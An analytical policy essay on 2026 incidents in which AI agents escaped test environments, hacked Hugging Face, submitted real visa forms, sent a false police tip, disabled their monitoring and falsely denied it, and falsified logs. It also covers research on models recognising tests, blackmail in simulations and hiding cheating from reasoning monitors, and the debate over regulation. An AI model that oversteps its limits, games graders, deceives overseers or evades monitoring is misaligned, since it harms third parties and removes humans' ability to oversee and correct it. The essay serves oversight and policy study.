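Anthropic's cases were stranger and did less damage. Hoefer recounts how a Claude model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the police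 still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic wrote that in most such cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied weakening it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

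*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations that summer. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have occurred.

Nobody knows the true number of incidents because the companies were slow to notice what their agents had done. Anthropic took about two months to detect the Philadelphia tip, then told the police within a week or two. The immediate disclosure rule that the White House task force announced in October would have shortened only the delay in telling the police.

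### The federal guidance of 16 October

The most detailed government response to these incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the definition applies even if the agents affect no one outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

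"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, or acts on a backdoor planted in the model, the guidance treats it as instructed and the result as an ordinary security breach. Excluding these cases separates two problems that need different remedies. The definition is harder to apply to the Hugging Face agents, which gave each other orders. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent was neither the operator nor an outside attacker, so the action presumably still counts as uninstructed.

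The guidance groups ten practices into five stages. OpenAI's summer shows why each stage is there.

| Stage | What the guidance recommends | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls and get staff ready to respond | Agents found previously unknown flaws in a service the tests relied on |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors | The system that reads agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests |
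| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity | Staff traced an alert to the message board on 27 June and let the test continue |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about a day after tracing the attack |

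Neither definition mentions the agent's aim. Suppose one agent submits a live visa form because the practice form is broken and it has learned to finish its work, while another submits the same form to learn how the government's website responds, for some later purpose of its own. Both have crossed their operator's limits without instruction, so both are control incidents. A press release that NSA (2026) issued four days after the guidance comes closest to addressing the agent's aim, but it refers only to actions "outside of the user's intent", which again compares the action with what a person wanted. It also mentions "real-world impacts", which the formal definition does not require. An agent that quietly disabled its own monitoring and did nothing else would meet the definition but might not fit the press release's summary.

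Leaving aims out of the definition is sensible, because an engineer who sees an agent in a government website should stop it before wondering why it is there. The guidance also takes more account of capable agents than most earlier policy, and tells developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes and weaknesses. Leaving out aims matters more after the emergency, when somebody has to decide what to fix. Blocking access to live websites solves most of the problem if the agent was only trying to finish a form, but an agent with some other purpose may pursue it by another route.

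### Over-persistence or early misalignment

The companies' own words support two readings of these events. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. When the news broke, Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, also called the attack accidental in the title of his post. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes a model that broke out and broke into Hugging Face so that it could cheat on a test. On this reading, OpenAI made a series of engineering mistakes. It gave very persistent agents impossible problems and enormous budgets, left them no good way to give up, and switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have.

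Several findings fit that account. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later tested a model with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The agents also showed some restraint. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, but asked the others first and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people.

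Yet in its own account, OpenAI also calls the behaviour "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot". Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One carried on after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

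The agents also helped each other in ways that are hard to explain as trying too hard at a task. Some deliberately risked failing their own problems to gather information for the rest. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and some earned rewards by doing so.

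*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the incident "a textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways. It argues that training models to complete tasks gives them goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to do the sorts of things that brought success before, and to gain capabilities that help with tasks in general. The last would be a mild form of power-seeking.

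The two readings overlap more than the argument between them suggests. "Over-persistence" describes how hard an agent tries, but not what it is trying to achieve. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a pass mark, and when one route seemed closed they tried others, including some they had identified as forbidden. This was misalignment in the sense used from the start, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, not have its agents fool a grader. It was also an accident, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The unsettled question is whether the model has any aim that lasts beyond the task and would affect what it does elsewhere.

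The false denial in October is harder to interpret, partly because much less about it is public. An agent that pushes too hard to finish a job might well disable a monitor that gets in its way, but it has less reason to lie about doing so afterwards, unless the lie also helps it finish. However, language models often make false statements about their own actions without any sign of a motive, so the denial could also be an ordinary error.

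### What would tell the readings apart

Researchers could give the same model the same impossible problems, but offer full credit for reporting that a problem cannot be solved. If the agents broke in only because they were stuck, nearly all the break-ins should stop. Another experiment would keep the task and instructions fixed and vary only the apparent chance that somebody will look. If the break-ins came from plain persistence, their rate should not change. Researchers could also watch what an agent does with stolen credentials once its problem is solved. An agent that broke in only to solve the problem has no further use for them, so it would be worrying if agents kept them for later or looked for similar access in unrelated work.

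OpenAI's hundredfold drop is a start, but the company changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show which change mattered or why. It could mean that a model with clear instructions has no inclination to break in, or that the inclination remains and the production setting suppresses it.

The model's training history could also help, because researchers could see when the behaviour appeared and what the company was rewarding at the time. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lie behind serious misbehaviour and how training produced them. Investigators could not examine this in August because the agreed terms excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not run experiments on the main model involved, whose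 weights OpenAI had quarantined. Quarantine is a sound precaution, but it prevents researchers from studying the model best suited to settling the question.

### Models that recognise tests

Any such experiment has to account for the fact that the model may know it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best models, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people did better with records of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

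*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, examined whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers had models manage email at an imaginary company, where the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. This suggests, but does not prove, that recognising a test changes behaviour, because the model's own answers determined the two groups of runs, which may have differed in other ways.

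Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing group, went further in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that somebody was testing their alignment. By intervening on those remarks, the researchers showed that awareness of a test reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

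The problem has already limited what testers can conclude. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Anthropic's assessment of the model reports that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but that the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

In July, awareness of being tested had the opposite effect. The agents at OpenAI recognised that they were taking a test and behaved worse because they considered what the grader would reward. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test of its conduct, but cheat when it recognises a test of its skill. Either way, the test doesn't directly measure how the model behaves in actual use, which is what officials mostly want to know.

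### What a clean test record is worth

It is possible to work out how much a clean record loses when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and fails at some rate *p* both in real use and in tests that it mistakes for real use. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, each test has only a (1 − *r*)*p* chance of exposing a failure. By the 3/*n* rule for military trials, *n* clean tests then support 95 per cent confidence only that *p* is below about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). For 3,000 clean tests, this gives:

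| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 90 per cent | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99 per cent | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and fails once in every hundred real uses, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. An official who read that result in the usual way would think the model ten times safer than the evidence supports. A model that recognises every test could pass them all and still fail in every real use.

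The testers could restore the original limit with 30,000 clean tests, but it would often take less effort to make the tests more convincing. Cutting the share of tests the agent recognises as tests from 90 per cent to 50 per cent helps as much as running five times as many. For example, developers can build tests from records of real work, so that fewer details reveal them as tests.

The harder problem is that testers do not know *r*. They can count how often a model remarks that it is in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If testers cannot rule out that the model recognises every test, they strictly cannot put any limit on *p*. Models can also mistake real use for a test, and a model that does so often will behave well in much of its real work, but this protection weakens as models get better at telling the two apart.

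Nobody has shown that a released model behaves as badly in use as the table allows, but the calculation shows how little a clean record can rule out. Evidence from use therefore matters more, so someone has to monitor models in use, and the records have to be accurate.

### Logs, off switches and reports

Officials who had prepared for accidents were ready for much of what happened in 2026. They knew to ask for logs, a way to stop a system, and reports, although the law did not always require reports. Investigators used the logs to reconstruct a four-day attack by hundreds of agents, and OpenAI could stop its tests once it understood what they were doing. Since the breach, the company has told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

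They were much less ready for false information from the system itself. Investigators can trust a flight recorder partly because the aircraft does not edit it. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7 per cent, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents meant to fool the grader, not people. But subtler forgeries would have been harder to find, and a false entry meant for the grader also misleads any person who reads it.

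The investigators then had to rely on AI to read the evidence. Some transcripts were millions of words long, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues caught none of them lying, but could not rule it out. This was probably the only way to do the work in six days, and relying on AI is also normal now in day-to-day monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, but the guidance cannot provide the people needed to review the data.

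Officials were also unprepared for failures that return in a different form after a fix. Engineers who improve a warhead's switches can expect the rest of the warhead to stay the same. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, it closed the weakness it knew about, but within about a day of restarting, new agents had found other ways to communicate. They had no memory of the old message board, and the agent that founded the main new one did not know there had been others. Having the same impossible problems, the same abilities and the same inclination to look for help was enough to lead them to the same result.

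Training can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor saw in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat. With strong enough pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer who looked only at the monitor's alarms would have thought the problem solved. OpenAI's main remedy since July is to monitor agents' reasoning more widely, and it calculates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The remedy also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend, as they did in July, when they worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed little sign of disguising their reasoning.

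Officials' categories do not help them notice such problems. Slides for incident responders from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, divide AI incidents into unintentional failures and intentional attacks. The first group includes "unauthorized decisions", along with user error and drifting data, and the second covers attacks by humans. An agent that falsifies its own log to get a better mark fits neither group. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, recognises part of this gap. It warns that standard incident response does not adequately address AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control, and that confused operators may shut down far more than necessary. In the United States, NIST plans to update its incident response guide.

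### The security engineers' reply

A security engineer might say none of this is new. While safety engineers have usually planned for parts that break, security engineers have always planned for opponents who think, lie and try again. They assume somebody is already inside the network, give each user only the access a task requires, check every request, and hire people to attack their own defences. Investigators expect intruders to have altered the logs, so they keep copies out of the intruders' reach. The federal guidance borrows heavily from this tradition. On this view, officials do not need a theory of misalignment, because they can treat an agent like a clever and possibly dishonest employee.

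The argument also applies to much more capable systems. Gruetzemacher builds on a proposal by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, an American research organisation, to base security on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get round. For instance, a machine cannot send data through a cable that somebody has removed. Such measures would push the system towards methods that carry a real risk of failure or discovery, such as persuading a person to help, though an attack would still be possible.

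This reply is largely right about containment. The breach in July involved some mundane security failings, and better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented it. The reply is less convincing about agents that people want to use, because each restriction also gets in the way of useful work (the always/never dilemma). Security engineers do not normally train the intruders they guard against. A developer who corrects an agent after each failure changes the adversary as well as the defences, and Baker and colleagues found that the change may be for the worse.

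Motives matter in security too. A bank plans differently for a thief who wants cash than for a spy who wants to stay unnoticed for years. With an AI agent, the defenders may not know whether it has a goal like one of these or is just trying to finish a task despite a broken form.

### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the response depend on that question. It covers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and the only useful work is making societies more resilient beforehand. The paper divides the remaining cases into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental case, people lose control because of how systems fit together, for example when many agents interact faster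 than anyone can follow or start to coordinate without anyone planning it. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control.

For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which officials install in advance and can reset quickly. These work because breaking the connection between the systems ends the trouble. An adversary will adapt to a cut-off, so adversarial cases need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, with somebody authorised to order each one. The first steps might be closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Later ones would shut down networks and deny the system computing power, and the last would cut off electricity on a scale that could itself kill people.

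Under this distinction, the accident framing is the right approach to one kind of danger, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart while an incident is under way. The Hugging Face breach was far too small to count as a loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense, but it had features of both types. Unplanned coordination between agents is one of his examples of an accident. Agents that falsify records and find a new route after a repair look more like an adversary, even if they are trying to beat an imaginary grader. He accepts that complex cases can overlap, and leaves aside how officials would detect an incident or verify its type.

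For small incidents, officials can reasonably assume the worse case. Isolating a test network, canceling every credential the agents could have seen, and keeping the evidence out of their reach do little harm, even if the cause turns out to be a broken form. The assumption is harder to justify as the measures become more drastic, because nobody should cut power to a city on the mere suspicion that a system caused a fault deliberately. Officials would first need good evidence of what the system was aiming at, which they would have to have gathered from smaller incidents like those of 2026.

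The distinction also affects when it is safe to restart. Engineers can restart a system after an accident once they have fixed the fault, but Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment after an adversarial incident before removing the threat brings back the original danger, perhaps with dormant copies of the system on other machines. After the outage of early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the company did not yet understand what the message board meant for containment. Testing resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

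## Why officials accept the framing, and which policies it favours

OpenAI's agents behaved more like intruders than like faulty parts, yet most of the American bills and guidance that followed ask for the logs, tests, audits and incident reports that a safety engineer would want. Officials probably find this approach attractive because it fits existing offices and budgets, requires no claim about what a machine wants, has worked in other industries, offers measurable steps, and offends neither party.

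The evidence for these reasons is thin, and most of what comes from officials is testimony. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey from 2022 and 2023, mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. In that study, Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and autonomous surgery. A researcher could learn more by describing the same danger to one group of officials as an accident and to another as a machine working against its makers, then comparing the policies each group supported. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though one may exist.

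### What officials and briefers report

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker would probably have been more receptive to a warning about faulty software.

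But dozens of other members of Congress, mostly Democrats, responded to the same warnings by calling for urgent action. They had already heard about the Hugging Face breach, which must have made the warnings easier to believe, so their reaction does not show how officials would have responded in 2021.

Briefings in Britain are more useful evidence because they began before the incidents. ControlAI, a campaign group, tells politicians directly that AI threatens humanity. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians of several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She had doubled the number of meetings by the time she wrote *What We Learned from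 Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

In March 2026, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment to create emergency powers to shut down AI systems. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, at least two of them had signed up to ControlAI's campaign, and the amendment was the first proposed British legislation to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. The sponsors were a small share of the 650 MPs, and the House had not considered the amendment when that assessment appeared. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more open to the message than those who decline. Still, the campaign shows that some officials will act on a direct warning, though it can't show whether more would have acted on a milder one.

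The evidence about offices and budgets is indirect. The Democrat who dismissed Coxon also told Solender that "it would be a waste" for committee staff to learn a lot about AI if a new select committee could do that work. Legislators with this attitude will find it easier to give a task to an agency that already has engineers. On 3 September, for example, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write guidelines for using AI agents safely. The bill to ban superintelligence, by contrast, would require a new cabinet department, which the libertarian magazine Reason mocked.

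Precedents from other industries seem to matter to politicians, but they can support strict measures as well as mild ones. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who introduced the superintelligence ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, complained that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also said letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

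The best evidence on measurable steps and bipartisan appeal comes from public opinion. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a poll that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests. The article appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot explain the result. However, the poll does not show that people liked the tests because they were measurable.

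*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in an experiment to choose between possible ways to regulate AI, and left-leaning and right-leaning respondents differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should be in charge. Congress has also had several bipartisan pairs of sponsors, including Gottheimer and Lawler, though Sanders and Casar both come from the left. But alarm about AI has crossed party lines too. In September, Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. General concern about AI may therefore explain the bipartisan support better than the accident framing does.

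### The dispute over the word "accident"

AI safety researchers have argued over whether to use the word "accident". *Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends calling misalignment an accident risk because outsiders otherwise assume the worry is misuse. In its example, a listener hears "accident", thinks of car crashes and factories, and wants to know more. The post puts her chance of looking into the subject at about 30 per cent, up from 10 per cent without the word, but both figures are guesses.

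The post adds that society is stricter about heavy machinery than about AI. A factory owner cannot run a dangerous machine just because an expert has a brilliant safety plan or because everyone involved means well.

The imaginary listener first asks whether more laboratory testing is needed, and the speaker has to explain that the tests themselves could be dangerous. So the word "accident" gets her attention but misleads her about the remedy. One commenter liked the idea and thought "accident" was the best word for the general public, but expected some safety researchers to dislike it. The word implies a departure from a safe normal course, whereas with AI the bad outcome may be the normal course. Another commenter thought war was a better comparison, because the danger is frightening when the machine acts on its own account.

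In January 2023, the AI safety researcher David Krueger made a different complaint in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" suggests malice and "accident" suggests surprise, so neither word describes a company that understands the danger and goes ahead because its competitors will. Krueger thought "accident" excused people who should have known better, though he objected mainly to sorting every risk into one of the two categories.

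Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that people need a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes from one that does so because its operators wanted it to. He had found that newcomers kept assuming the second, however often he said he meant the first. He also denied that calling something an "accident" excuses anyone. If a driver closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, people call it an accident and still blame him. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island likewise assigned plenty of blame.

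Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it natural to separate disasters by whether the developers intended them. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, because the dictator's intentions would no longer affect the outcome. He also warned against replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the danger had nothing to do with them. He did worry, however, that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

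The two sides were closer by the end. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything, such as a war where each side's AI follows orders and nobody survives. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, pointed out that calling a risk "structural" can excuse people even more than calling it an "accident", because it suggests that no particular company did wrong. Krueger accepted this but also saw the opposite danger, that people would think the whole solution was for developers to be more careful.

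Byrnes is probably right about ordinary English, but Krueger is concerned with what people do after hearing the word. A disagreement about policy lay behind this concern. Byrnes wanted researchers to work out a kind of manual for building human-level AI without a catastrophe, which everyone would then have to follow. Krueger answered that people could decide not to build it, and he thought a permanent ban would be easier to agree on than a ban until it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off building it forever. An official who thinks of AI danger as an accident will probably want a manual like the one Byrnes proposed.

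By 2026, at least one official was using harsher language. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### Which policies the framing supports

The accident framing strongly supports measures that make failures rarer or easier to learn from, but gives much less support to measures that stop people from building a system at all.

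| Policy | Argument from accidents | What else its supporters need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and investigation | Engineers learn from failures | The failures will be small enough to survive |
| Standards, testing and audits | They find faults before a system is in use | Systems behave in tests as they do in use |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Somebody must be able to stop a malfunction | The shutdown will work even if the system resists |
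| Approval before release | Airliners and reactors need it | Regulators can recognise a dangerous model |
| A temporary pause | Regulators ground aircraft after crashes | Companies that have had no accident should stop too |
| A ban on AI that builds better AI | Weak, since nothing need have failed | People would lose the ability to understand or stop the result |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Weak, since engineers usually expect to improve a design | No achievable level of safety would be enough |

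The last row has an exception within accident research. Charles Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies because no amount of care would prevent catastrophic accidents. Someone who accepts his theory and thinks superintelligence is such a technology can support a ban without believing that a machine could have goals. Officials have mostly borrowed from more hopeful examples, such as airlines and submarines, where operators kept the technology and made it safer.

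The case for a ban depends largely on whether people could recover from a failure. Tests that catch nine dangerous systems in ten would be reasonable protection if the tenth caused a billion dollars of damage, but badly inadequate if it permanently took control from people.

### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Congress has not passed it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a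 system to the public.

Some of the sponsors' reasons fit the accident framing. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and criticises OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its breach. Sanders also told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

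Other reasons go beyond accidents. In the announcement, the sponsors make a structural argument, that the companies are racing each other, and also accuse them of breaking their word. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each said they would pause or stop development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but the sponsors saw no meaningful steps toward doing so. Sanders added the extreme case, that an AI smarter than people "could act independently of human control". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

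The hardest part of the bill to defend is its list of "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, owning, funding or using a system that showed even one of them. Two of the six are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. They may well want that, but it makes the bill much broader than its title suggests.

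The list also conflicts with the accident practices described earlier. According to Roll Call, it includes the ability to deceive people. A developer who tests a model and finds that it deceives users would learn that the company owns an illegal system. The penalties reach 20 years in prison and apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. NASA gets candid reports from pilots by protecting them from punishment for honest mistakes, whereas this bill would give an engineer a strong reason not to run the test. An exemption for developers who promptly report their findings could reduce the conflict.

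### The coalition letter

On 16 September, between the bill's announcement and its release, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published and signed, cites the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". It describes the most advanced AI as a substantial catastrophic risk to humanity and plausibly an existential one, which is stronger language than accident planning requires.

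The signatories nevertheless asked for measures familiar from aviation: safety standards that the government sets and enforces, independent evaluations of models, and mandatory audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to add stricter rules. They did not ask for a pause or a ban, although they called their list a minimum.

Several signatories are known for much greater alarm, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Malo Bourgon of Bensinger's institute. Others, such as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, mostly work on consumer and family concerns. A coalition this broad can only ask for what all its members will sign. The more alarmed members may see mandatory testing as a step towards something stricter, while the others may consider it enough.

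The agreement did not extend to the ban. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the letter. When the ban appeared a week later, he told Roll Call that its sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach".

### Do modest measures lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of the accident framing can argue that it leads to stricter rules later, because officials who have set up incident reporting will learn what AI systems do and can then ask for more. Critics can argue that modest measures make officials feel they have dealt with the problem, so they turn to something else. Officials' actions after the summer of 2026 give each side some support.

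President Trump changed his position fastest. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Fifteen days later he signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to monitor their models and hire auditors. These accident measures went further than his earlier position of doing almost nothing, but they were voluntary, and he has shown little interest in binding ones.

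In 2025, Senator Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) to create a programme in the Energy Department for evaluating advanced AI. The bill mentioned superintelligence and the loss of human oversight, so legislators can propose testing for reasons that go well beyond accidents. In September 2026 the two senators made the same request more urgently, asking for a vote on the bill and writing that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do to computer networks.

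Sanders did ask for more than accident measures, but he had done so before the breaches. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres to protect humanity, and objected to billionaires making decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy. After the breaches he moved to a permanent ban and made the companies' loss of control his central argument. The breaches gave him better evidence for a position close to his earlier one.

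Casar's change of emphasis in November is the best example of outside evaluation, which the accident framing supports, leading to a stricter demand. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. He later described a "skinny bill" on this as a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it, Reason reports. This time an evaluation, rather than an accident, had given him evidence for a limit on development. His new request was narrower than the ban he had introduced in September, but might have a better chance of passing.

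ARI also went from asking Congress in 2025 for a voluntary hub for incident reports to asking for binding standards and mandatory audits by September 2026. That fits the idea of a stepping stone, though ARI is an advocacy group and may have wanted binding rules all along.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is evidence for the critics' view. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced it after the same run of incidents and on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, but Common Dreams notes that its guidelines would be voluntary. Greater worry about AI may not be enough to move officials beyond voluntary guidelines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who saw AI mainly as a risk much more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety to regulation aimed at innovation. But their level of worry made less difference to whether they wanted governments or companies to regulate, or whether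 they wanted national or international rules. The study compared members of the public, so it does not show how a warning changes an official's views.

The effect of the framing is hard to separate from that of events, because the breaches, the resignation at Anthropic and the companies' own calls for regulation all came within a few months. The new Congress may provide a clearer test in 2027. If legislators who backed voluntary guidelines then support Casar's narrower ban, the modest measures will at least not have prevented stronger action. If they cite the accord's auditors as a reason to vote against the ban, critics will have a strong case that the modest measures did hinder it.
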